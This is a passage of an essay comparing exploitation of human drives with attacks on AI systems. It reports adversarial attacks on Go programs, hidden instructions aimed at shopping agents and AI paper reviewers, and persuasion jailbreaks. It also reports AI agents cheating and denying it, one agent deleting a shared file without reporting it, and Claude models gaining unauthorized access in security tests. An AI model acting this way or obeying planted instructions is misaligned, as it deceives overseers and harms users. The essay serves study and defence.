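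A reader of the essay replied that markets can sell self-control too. People who find candy bars too tempting can choose to work somewhere without a vending machine, and a supermarket could attract customers by hiding its sweets. There is some demand for this, but people took up free phone limits much more readily than smokers put their own money at risk. Restraint is also harder to sell than candy, because customers have to recognize their problem and be willing to pay to solve it.

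In *The age of superstimuli* (2018), the AI researcher Richard Ngo applied the argument to a whole day. Ngo's typical person wakes to notifications from websites that have tested every detail, eats sugary cereal while reading about the world's most shocking events, and ends the day with hours of gaming. Ngo expected defences to keep lagging behind and thought banning addictive algorithms would be almost impossible. Meta's 2026 settlement partly supports this, because states could limit how long teenagers use the feed but most of the ranking stayed in place.

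Ngo's list also includes superstimuli that can arise without anyone exploiting people. Reading about far more successful people could make someone feel inadequate, even if the newspaper had no interest in causing that feeling. Because the essay counts any greatly amplified version of something people evolved to respond to as a superstimulus, it shows how common superstimuli are but not how many of them a search produced.

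### Did human drives survive?

Novelty would look like the main problem if evolved drives had mostly collapsed in the modern world. dynomight scored how strongly people still pursue seven goals that probably helped their ancestors reproduce, where 10 out of 10 means as strongly as their ancestors did. dynomight says the scores are made up.

| Goal | Score | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Status and esteem | 10 | None |
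| Food, water, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 | Unhealthy diets |
| Safety | 9 | Carelessness about risks such as traffic |
| Finding a mate | 8 | Technological substitutes and competing activities |
| Keeping a mate | 8 | Hard to compare with tribal life |
| Parenting | 7 | Falling fertility |
| Friends and family | 6 | Awkwardness, and substitutes such as television |

The average is 8.2. The high score for status is based on Eli Tyre's argument in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that people still reliably learn what status is and care about it.

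These scores are evidence against the idea that modern life has broken most human drives, but not against the idea that sellers exploit them, because a seller can exploit only a drive that still works. A platform can hold people's attention with like counts because people care about approval as much as ever, and dynomight would give them full marks for caring. The goals that lost points because of technology or television also suggest that substitutes, many of them for sale, are part of the problem.

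Cannell argues more broadly that evolution succeeded with humans at the species level, even though many individuals leave no children. Cannell estimates that human genes have more than 10,000 times as many copies as those of a typical great ape species. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, Cannell would also expect to find ruins left by clever animals that had died out, but there are none.

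Cannell's critics object to that measure. TekhneMakre, who debates Cannell in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, argues that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the species grows. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than non-carriers but lowers everyone's reproduction a little can spread even as the population shrinks. Nate Soares similarly argues in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value.

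By the end of the debate, TekhneMakre drops the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution has no long-term plans, and argues more narrowly that selection for one thing can produce a creature that pursues another. Cannell accepts that individuals vary widely but maintains that only the species' success matters.

Population is a poor measure of whether a species is being exploited. One commenter on Cannell's essay notes that only cattle outweigh humans in total body mass, and that they do so because people breed them for food. Cattle are an evolutionary success by that measure, even though farmers are using them. The size of the human population likewise can't show whether a feed works against its users' values.

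### Do falling birth rates need an exploiter?

Yudkowsky ends his essay by speculating that populations may be shrinking because markets offer ever more tempting alternatives to raising children. But birth rates can fall without anyone exploiting a drive. Contraception, education and better jobs for women give people reasons to have fewer children, and people may be glad to have the choice.

The best evidence for a link between technology and falling births comes from *Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026). Until February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only on AT&T's network, so the paper compares counties with almost complete AT&T coverage to counties with almost none. It estimates that iPhone access reduced births by 4.5–8.0% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2–6.6% among those aged 20 to 24. Scaled up to the whole country, this reduction would explain 33–52% of the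 fall in the fertility rate between 2007 and 2011. Coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which didn't yet sell the iPhone, had no such effect.

In *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, the demographer Dowd (2026) doubts that the iPhone caused the fall in births. Counties with AT&T coverage were richer and much more urban, and the 2008 recession may have hit them differently. In one of the two analyses, the reweighted comparison group of 1,399 counties carried only as much information as 77 would. Only 12–13% of Americans aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone in 2011. For owners alone to produce the estimated effect in that age group, they would have needed to have roughly a quarter to a half fewer children. Friends' and partners' phones could account for some of the effect, but the estimate still looks too large.

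Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence of exploitation. The App Store opened in 2008 and Instagram in October 2010, so for most of the period people had few of the apps that now compete for their attention. Phones could reduce births by making it easier to stay at home, which would be a failure caused by novelty, or by helping people find information about contraception, which many would not call a failure.

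The pattern by age also makes birth rates a poor measure of harm. Between 2007 and 2024, American birth rates fell by 70% among women aged 15 to 19 but rose by 14% among those aged 35 to 39, and the overall decline was steepest for unintended births. Many women were therefore avoiding or postponing births they didn't want. To show exploitation, researchers would have to identify people who wanted children but didn't have them because of a product.

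### New technology, willing customers and human exploiters

Exploiting evolved drives usually requires new technology, such as computers to rank a feed, but the technology doesn't determine how people use it. Its effects depend on what its owner optimizes for. Five companion apps discouraged users from leaving, while Flourish, which works in much the same way, never did. Exploitation can also occur without any technology, as when cuckoos exploit other birds.

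People also look for supernormal stimuli on their own. They follow angry social media accounts, refine fudge recipes and brew strong beer at home. Some of this is harmful, and it would be wrong to blame a seller for it. But a home cook tests a few recipes and feels the effects personally. A company can test thousands and judge them only by sales, while its customers bear any later harm to their health. People searching for themselves are therefore more limited in what they can try and have more reason to stop.

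The last objection is that the exploiters are people too. A manager who approves a more compulsive design may want money and the admiration of colleagues, so the exploitation also comes from evolved drives in a new environment. This is true of the manager's motives, but motives don't determine which designs survive. A manager who drops a compulsive design out of conscience may lose customers to a rival who keeps it, unless a rule binds them both.

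## What happens when users and other AI systems search for a deployed model's weaknesses?

Users and other AI systems that search for a model's weaknesses often find some. They have found ways to beat Go programs far stronger than any human, get high marks for empty answers, and produce images of static that a model ranks above a cure for cancer. Developers can train a system to resist a known attack fairly easily, but a new search often finds a variant that works. Much of the evidence comes from small or older models, and some newer ones resist manipulation much better.

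### What a model has in place of drives

Language models have tendencies learned in training rather than evolved drives such as hunger or the wish for approval. These tendencies include favouring polished wording, trusting labels that look official and taking the first offer. They may have been harmless or useful in training, much as a gull's preference for big round objects was harmless in its nest. Anyone who gains from a model's choices can look for inputs that trigger these tendencies. An adversarial input is one that someone finds by search to make a system err.

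A deployed model is easier to search for weaknesses than a person is. Its weights usually stay the same between updates, so an attacker can try thousands of inputs, and if each attempt starts afresh, the model responds to the last as it would have to the first. The gull chicks, by contrast, lost interest in a dummy head they saw too often. If the developer has released the model for download, the attacker can also practise on a private copy.

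People and AI systems searching for a model's weaknesses can exploit details that are irrelevant to its decision. In *Model Hypnosis* (2026), researchers showed Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a list of ten animals and then asked whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones. The probability of "yes" was 0.00 when the list included a sugar glider, a wombat and a koala, and 0.96 when it included an antelope, a locust and a cobra. In another test, changing only the typos in a passage about a morning walk raised a similar model's probability of choosing 5 over 7 from 0.10 to 0.96.

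No single animal name needs to have a large effect, because the effects add up. Raising a probability from 0.4% to 96% multiplies the odds by about 6,000, and ten names can do that if each multiplies the odds by about 2.4. The effects would mostly cancel in a random list, as they would with random changes to a product's features.

### How a weak player beat the best Go programs

Go players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. By 2022 the best Go programs were far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against one of them, the open-source KataGo. The attacker played repeatedly against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To look ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It started against early, weaker versions and moved on to stronger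 ones as it began to win.

The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own training and won 99.9% of games against a version that did not look ahead. The researchers blocked it with a rule about passing and searched for another attack. The second attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% when KataGo ran ten million steps of search before each move.

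Both attackers were so weak at Go that amateurs could beat them, yet they defeated a program that beats professionals. The second attack also worked on other top programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

In the second attack, the attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring around some of the attacker's stones. A player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, but a group is safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. KataGo fails to detect that the ring is in danger, and the attacker captures it.

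KataGo's creator, David Wu, suggests why in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players tell real eyes from false ones by checking who holds the four corner points around the eye. This rule of thumb works for ordinary groups but can fail for a group that loops back on itself. Wu thinks the network learned similar patterns and applies them to such groups, which it rarely saw in training.

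KataGo's weakness therefore began as a gap in its experience, like a gull's with giant eggs. KataGo had learned by playing copies of itself, which rarely built such rings, so the gap did almost no harm until someone searched for it.

### Attempts to fix the Go programs

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The first was KataGo's official networks, which had trained on hand-made examples of the ring attack. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer.

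| Defence | Games lost to attacks already known | Games lost to the strongest new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attack on the first defence needed 8% as much computing as the defence, and the attack on the second needed 26%. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, with a different size or different stones inside it. People find the variations about equally easy to handle, but the defended programs did not generalize from one to the next.

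The defences did increase the computing needed for a successful attack. Against the program from the nine-round defence, one attack that took little computing won 81% of games when the program searched a moderate amount, but only 4% when it searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues found that each round used 18 times as much computing to find an attack as to learn to resist it. A developer who could find attacks with less computing could train against many more of them.

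Changing the network's design can help against a known attack. *ResTNet* (2024) combined two types of network and cut the success rate of the original ring attack from 70% to about 24%, but this is little evidence of how well the new design would resist attacks trained against it.

Wu says in the Go Magic interview that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because people added more examples by hand. But there are too many possible variations to cover, and he considers the underlying problem unsolved. In August 2026, KataGo began switching its training games to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than its earlier ones. The transformer program that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to ring attacks, so greater strength alone is no reason to expect the weakness to disappear.

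### Agents that shop

Sellers could make money by finding weaknesses in software that buys things. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes tests in a mock online shop, where an AI agent chose one product from a grid of listings. The researchers randomly varied the listings' positions, badges, prices and ratings to estimate how much each affected the agent's choice.

In their formula, each feature multiplies a listing's odds of being chosen. In one set of about 3,950 choices from September 2025, an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied the odds by 8.9. If eight listings were otherwise equal, each would get 12.5% of purchases. Giving one of them the badge would raise its share to

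8.9 ÷ (8.9 + 7) ≈ 56%

The table shows the same calculation for other changes, and for agents with extra instructions.

| Change to one of eight equal listings | No extra instruction | Told to ignore position | Told to ignore position and prioritize price |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 56% | 39% | 16% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 20% | 21% | 14% |
| Price 10% lower | 15% | 15% | 22% |
| "Sponsored" label | 10% | 9% | 10% |

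A badge had about as much effect as cutting the price by two-thirds, if the formula holds for changes that large. The agents avoided sponsored products, so they had some resistance to advertising, but platforms also control the badges. In a grid of equal listings, the top row would get about 66% of purchases if the agent had no extra instruction. Telling the agent to ignore position lowered that to 60%, and telling it to prioritize price as well lowered it to 45%. An instruction can therefore weaken a bias without removing it, and a shopper has to know about the bias to write the instruction.

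Sellers can also change the listing itself. The same researchers had an AI system make small edits to product descriptions to suit AI buyers, and some products gained a substantial share of purchases. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) tested the effect of pictures by showing two options to models that interpret images and asking them to choose. Editing an option's picture raised its chance of being chosen by about 20–40 percentage points, even without repeated testing to find the best edit. One defence the paper tested was to have another model even out irrelevant visual differences before the choice.

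Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The most damaging bias was a tendency to accept the first offer received. Every model showed it, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer 100% of the time in some conditions. GPT-4.1, in its least biased case, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. If real agents behaved like this, a business would gain more by replying faster than by improving its product or lowering its price.

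Microsoft also let some businesses cheat, for example by inventing awards or hiding instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. GPT-4o and two small open models sent all their payments to the cheating business when it used the strongest hidden instructions. The difference between models is encouraging because it shows that AI buyers don't have to have this weakness.

These experiments measure what agents choose, not how well those choices serve the buyer. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) makes this point about several studies of commercial influence on shopping agents. An agent that takes the first offer may still buy a good product. The buyer loses more when a seller uses a bias to sell something the buyer would have rejected.

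### Judges and reviewers

Models also judge people's work, and they tend to favour text written by models. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. They usually chose the model's version, for both products and scientific papers. The researchers worry that people who write their own applications or advertisements will lose out to people who use AI.

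*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed the experiments on products and papers and detected no extra preference for a model's own text, although Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had earlier found that models recognize and prefer text they generated themselves. If models share a taste for model-written text, text from any popular model may appeal to the buyer's model, so a seller doesn't need to know which one the buyer uses.

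Automated judges can also give high marks to answers with no useful content. Researchers often test a chatbot by having a strong model compare its answers with a rival's. In 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues entered a "null model" in one such test, AlpacaEval 2.0. The model gave every question the same irrelevant reply, which they had designed to confuse the judge. It won 86.5% of comparisons after the test's usual correction for length. In 2025, Yulai Zhao and colleagues found that models checking answers to reasoning problems sometimes accepted a lone colon, or an opening phrase such as "Thought process:", as a correct answer. Such errors matter even more when developers use a judge's scores to train another model.

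People have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers of scientific papers outside the laboratory. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 research papers with lead authors from 14 institutions. The instructions, in white or tiny text, were for AI reviewers to give a positive review. A Waseda University professor who co-authored one of the papers defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. But an instruction to praise the paper also benefits its authors, and an instruction to include an odd word in the review could have exposed AI use without that benefit.

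In an experiment by Rui Ye and colleagues, hidden text in papers raised the scores that models gave them and made the models' reviews agree less with human ones. In a simulation, manipulating 5% of reviews pushed 12% of the papers in the top 30% out of that group. Honest authors would therefore lose places to manipulators, even though nobody had tampered with the reviews of their papers.

### Persuading a chatbot as if it were a person

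Users can find some of a model's weaknesses by trying techniques that already work on people. In 2025, Lennart Meincke and colleagues tested seven persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The techniques included appealing to authority, flattering the model, claiming that everyone else agrees, and starting with a small request. Robert Cialdini, the psychologist who made the list famous, was one of the researchers.

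In 28,000 conversations, the researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to help with making a regulated drug. It complied 33% of the time when the request used no persuasion technique and 72% of the time when it used one. Starting with a smaller request was especially effective for insults. The model called the user a jerk 19% of the time when asked directly, but every time if it had first agreed to use a milder insult.

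People may behave consistently because they want to see themselves as consistent, or want others to. The model can do the same without such a motive, because it learned from human writing in which people who have agreed to one request often agree to the next, and it may continue that pattern.

The practical danger is smaller than the figures suggest. An insult the user requested is harmless, and GPT-4o mini was a small model even at the time. The effect was weaker in a pilot test on the larger GPT-4o. Still, a model can pick up human weaknesses from human text, so attackers can start with persuasion techniques that salespeople already know.

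### Inputs that a model likes as much as possible

Tinbergen made a red rod that gull chicks pecked at faster than at a realistic head. The closest parallel in AI is a 2026 project by the Center for AI Safety, described in its paper *AI Wellbeing*. Researchers searched for text and images that a model would prefer to anything else, and called the results "euphorics".

The search needs a score for how much a model prefers something. The researchers asked models to choose between many pairs of options and fitted a score to each. In this kind of formula, an option's value varies around an average μ with a standard deviation σ, and the probability of choosing A over B is

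Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Suppose B has an average of 1, A has an average of 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model then chooses A about 76% of the time. If a search raises A's average to 4.5, the model chooses it more than 99% of the time.

The researchers made each image by starting with random noise and repeatedly adjusting every pixel to raise the score. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the paper, reports that on one model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the image overtook the best natural picture after about 75 of 500 steps. The images look like coloured static to people, but the models described kittens, baby pandas, smiling faces and gardens. The models also ranked the images above at least 97% of 644 written descriptions, including one of a cure for cancer.

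The text versions are easier for people to understand. One describes warm sunlight, children's laughter, fresh bread and a loved one's hand. When models made hypothetical choices between pieces of text, they chose descriptions like this over ones about saving a human life.

A preference on a questionnaire might not affect behaviour, so the researchers also had models choose among four unlabelled options for 100 rounds. One option led to euphoric images and the others to ordinary or unpleasant ones. After trying each option, the models could choose freely. Choosing at random would have led to the euphoric images 25% of the time.

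| Model | Share of choices for euphoric images |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |

Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, calls this behaviour addiction, which is too strong a comparison. Addiction requires harm or failed attempts to stop, not just a repeated preference like ordering the same dish on four visits out of five. The images caused no meaningful drop in the models' scores on standard tests of ability, and they only slightly affected which requests the models refused.

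The experiment meets the definition of a supernormal stimulus better than many human examples do, if a trained response can stand in for an evolved one. The researchers compared artificial images with natural ones on the same scale, and the artificial ones scored higher. Most claims about pornography or social media lack such a comparison. The images were also tuned to particular models, as a cuckoo's begging call is tuned to its host. An image that worked on one model had little or no effect on others, whereas the ring attack in Go worked on several programs. A seller would therefore have to repeat the search for each model.

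These results don't show that models feel pleasure. The search used only choices between pairs, but it also raised the models' ratings of their own happiness from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, which the researchers take as a sign that the different measures reflect something real. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, is more cautious. In the project's main tests, researchers pasted transcripts of conversations into a model's memory as if it had taken part, then asked which had made it happier. Across 42 models, answers to such comparisons had an average correlation of only 0.47 with the models' happiness ratings. Williams argues that the tests can't distinguish pleasure from a preference, a judgement about value or playing a role. The distinction matters for the welfare of AI systems, but a seller can use a model's preferences to influence its choices whether or not the model feels anything.

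A search can also exaggerate a response that has nothing to do with liking. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) used a model that predicts human brain activity. For a brain area that specializes in faces, the model predicted a response about four times as strong to an image found by search as to a photograph of a face. A real brain might respond differently, but companies with accurate models of people's responses could search those models first and test only the best results on people.

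### What hardening has achieved

The simplest defences deal with one known bias at a time, by telling an agent to ignore position or having another model tidy up the pictures. They require few resources, and a developer can update every copy of a model at once, which no public health campaign can do for people. Tseng and colleagues suggest also updating a system while an attacker is still trying to learn its weaknesses, so that the attacker could not practise against a fixed target.

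Newer models are better at ignoring hidden instructions. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that its own testing system succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 browsing the web, and said this was still a meaningful risk. A 1% success rate protects well against a single attempt, but if attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

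People also look for ways around the training that makes models refuse dangerous requests, and attacks that adapt to a model's responses work far better than fixed ones. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), adaptive attacks had success rates of 5.76% against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% against the newer Fable 5, and 8.19% against its update, Fable 5.1.

The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 shows that a new version can reverse earlier progress. Part of the rise may reflect a deliberate trade-off, because Fable 5.1 answered 76% of a matched set of test prompts and Fable 5 only 56%. A model that refuses more requests gives attackers fewer openings but is less useful to everyone else. The study found that the difference in response rates explained much of the rise for one type of attack but not for another, where Fable 5.1 really was easier to manipulate. Developers therefore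 have to search for weaknesses again after every update, even if the model passed the last round of tests.

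## What does the human case imply for aligning AI?

If evolved drives fail mainly when someone searches for their weak points, an AI system's values may hold up well in situations that are new but not designed to exploit them. This is only partly reassuring, because people attack AI systems from the day of release, and training itself rewards a model for finding errors in its grader. Developers can monitor and repair a model far more easily than anyone can repair a person. But an attacker can keep trying against a model that doesn't become more cautious with repeated attempts, and every copy of the model has the same weaknesses.

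### Two readings of the human record

On the hopeful reading, most human drives survived a drastic change in environment. People moved from foraging bands to cities within a few hundred generations, and most still care about food, safety, status, friends and children. Many of the worst failures, such as compulsive gambling on slot machines, needed a seller who profited from them. If AI systems are similar, developers mainly have to stop optimizers from searching for a system's weak points, and don't have to foresee every new situation.

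People who find the human case worrying accept this history but compare a deployed AI system to the gambler rather than to the average city dweller. Anyone who could profit from an assistant's mistakes has a reason to look for them and can start looking as soon as it is deployed.

The two readings are mostly consistent about people but differ on how much attacks matter for AI. Attacks can cause most failures even when they are a small share of conversations. Suppose a model does something harmful in one in a million ordinary conversations and one in a hundred attacks. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, 100 million conversations will include about 100 failures in ordinary use and 1,000 under attack.

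### Does evolution say anything about training?

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks the human record is no guide to how AI will turn out. Evolution changes genes once a generation, while a brain learns throughout life. Pope calculates that even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Modern and ancestral people therefore each learned from scratch in different environments, so comparing them is like comparing two separate training runs. The comparison doesn't show how a single trained model behaves when its circumstances change.

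The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out another difference, which is that natural selection could not have made people want inclusive fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean from human text early in training, so developers can try to train models to value them.

Pope's objection weakens both the usual argument that AI will turn out misaligned because humans did and the hopeful reading of the human case. If we can learn nothing about AI from people's neglect of fitness, we can learn nothing from their lasting interest in status either. The objection has less effect on the comparison between exploiting people and exploiting AI. A gambler with forty years' experience of money who sits down at a slot machine is a trained system facing a stimulus that someone tuned against it. The attacks on Go programs followed the same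 pattern, even though those programs did not evolve.

### Training searches for the grader's errors

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which predicts how much people will approve of a reply. Training favours whatever gets a high score, including replies that the reward model overrates. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, notes that exploiting the reward model is therefore part of the training objective. This resembles a snack company exploiting its customers' evolved tastes, with the language model as the company and the reward model as the customer.

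Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models to copy its judgements, optimized a language model's replies to score well on the smaller models, and scored those replies with the large one. As optimization continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, but the score from the large model rose, levelled off and then fell.

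One of their methods was to generate n replies and keep the one with the highest score. For that method, the real improvement in quality was roughly

d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the model's usual ones, and d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α describes how useful the reward model is at first, and β describes how fast its errors take over. Quality peaks when d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself, they fitted a similar curve, d × (α − β × ln d).

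The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the reward model's scores follow a bell curve.

| Replies generated | Reward model's score for the winner (standard deviations above average) | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.81 |

A developer who saw only the middle column would keep going past the peak at about 150 replies. Larger reward models reached higher peaks in the experiment. Developers can also stop early, or collect new human judgements as the model changes. Training a model only to imitate people greatly reduces the incentive to exploit a grader, but the FAR.AI essay notes that imitation limits the model to about human ability.

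### How often current models cheat

A grader can also be a program, such as a set of tests that code has to pass. A model trained this way may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the grader will reward. OpenAI calls the second habit reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that training may produce this habit because tracking the grader earns a high reward under almost any scoring rule. The paper cites earlier work in which a version of OpenAI's o3 model reasoned about graders more and more as training went on.

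The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 toTrack how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) puts Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8% and describes an agent told to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report this.

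The wide range suggests that training on scores doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But a model that rarely cheats on one test may still cheat on another. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, is much more alarmed. In November 2026 he told a Toronto audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that part of the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his estimate of "something like a coin flip" if development continues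 as fast as possible.

This is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement, and it depends on how quickly AI becomes more capable as well as on how graders fail. Wells reports that Christiano also sees meaningful risk within the next six to 12 months. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he expects better graders and fixes for cheating to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

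### Do values have to withstand every input?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent with good values doesn't need a perfect grader. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*, he compares two children. One cares about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work, and the other cares about working hard. If the first child becomes clever enough, he will look for plans that earn a high rating without the work, so his mother's ratings have to be right about every plan he could think of. The second child has no reason to look for such plans, because they don't involve working hard.

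On Turner's account, a value is an influence on decisions. A liking for candy might consist of thousands of small tendencies, such as reaching for candy when hungry, and someone who lost a few of them would still like candy. These tendencies guide a person's search for plans, but the person isn't searching for whatever would trigger them most strongly.

He adds that an agent able to think about its own thinking would avoid inputs that fool it. For example, an agent that wants to make diamonds could improve its manufacturing, or it could imagine in detail a superintelligence that might trick it into approving a useless plan. The agent can predict that imagining the superintelligence would lead to fewer diamonds, so it has a reason not to do it.

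Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that this only hides the conflict. The programmer and the agent each want diamonds as they understand them, and where their understandings differ, the agent may see a clever new method where the programmer sees a loophole. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing. He explained that he objects to agents whose main goal is a high grade, not to every agent that uses a grader.

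Rohin Shah asks how the second child came to have the right value. A mother who rewards hard work might raise a child who loves a challenge, takes increasingly hard courses and gets worse and worse grades. Shah also doubts that wanting diamonds removes the problem of errors. If the agent finds a cheaper process that leaves impurities in the stones, it has to decide whether they still count as diamonds, and a long search for savings will keep turning up borderline cases. Turner answers that this agent may stumble on errors, whereas one that wants high grades searches for them.

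That difference matters because a search aimed at errors finds far more of them than an undirected search does. But Turner's argument assumes an agent that already has roughly the right values, and the evidence on reward-seeking suggests that current training can produce an agent more like the first child.

### Attacks from outside the agent

Turner's argument is about what an agent does to itself, so it offers little reassurance when someone else chooses the inputs. In one of his own examples, a man is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If he knows this, he will stay away, but an enemy could still find a way to bring him there. Similarly, KataGo's opponents beat it by luring it into ring positions that it had nothing to gain from entering.

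An AI agent can take precautions against its known weaknesses, such as asking its owner before making a large payment. But it can't completely avoid text written by strangers, because a useful assistant has to read web pages and emails.

Other agents can also be a bad influence without attacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate cheat successfully, and 34% did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. The habit carried over to a different problem with no teammates' work to copy, where 70% of agents that had seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

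### How the defences compare

People and AI models have different strengths against exploitation.

| | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Laws and norms can take decades | One update can reach every copy |
| Monitoring | Expensive and intrusive | Developers can log and check what a model does |
| Variety | A trick that works on one person may fail on another | Copies share the same weaknesses |
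| Repeated attempts | People get bored, suspicious or angry | A new conversation can start with no memory of the last |
| Learning from an attack | Often immediate | Usually waits for an update |

Some problems with AI models can be fixed much faster than others. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. By the end of August, the company had strengthened its containment and monitoring, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also blamed two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier reports, but knowing about them had not been enough to remove them.

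Shared weaknesses change the worst case more than the average. Suppose a trick has an independent 5% chance of working on each of 1,000 people. It will fool about 50 of them, and almost never more than 75. Now suppose the trick has a 5% chance of working on a model that runs as 1,000 copies. The average is still 50, but the trick fools either all of the copies or none. Real copies differ a little, because they have different instructions and some randomness in their replies. This uniformity also helps the developer, who has only one model to fix.

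Repeated attempts can get past even a resistant AI model. According to Gray Swan's figures, 4,508 people in a public contest in November 2026 sent 5.7 million messages to try to make AI models break their rules, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least resistant. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would need about 230 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once against the most resistant model, and 6 against the least resistant.

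But some attempts are more likely to succeed than others. Participants sent an average of more than 1,200 messages each, yet only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded. Skill therefore seems to matter more than persistence, at least until a skilled attacker publishes a method others can copy.

### Can a model reflect its way out?

People can reflect on what tempts them and protect themselves from it, for example by setting a phone limit a day in advance. A model that recognizes manipulation could similarly refuse a request or alert its user. How much this helps depends partly on how accurate the model's values have to be.

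Carlsmith argues that an AI's values don't have to be exactly right or especially human. A program can sort photographs of cats reliably even if its concept of a cat differs from ours and it mislabels a few doctored pictures. Similarly, a model might care about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in training but differs from it in some odd cases. The model is still safe if the two concepts match in the dangerous situations it actually meets.

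How the model uses the concept also matters. Recognizing a cat takes a less exact idea of cats than producing the most catlike image possible. The gulls' idea of an egg worked well enough in a natural nest, but it failed when Baerends tested hundreds of dummies. Carlsmith wants a model to use honesty as a filter, rejecting dishonest actions and then choosing among the rest on other grounds. This takes a less exact idea of honesty than searching for the most honest action would.

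An attacker can recreate the problem by searching for cases where honesty and schmonesty differ. Carlsmith's standard covers only the inputs a model actually receives, but attackers choose some of those inputs, so his case is stronger for new situations than for hostile ones. Even so, he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives to keep smarter-than-human systems from seeking power.

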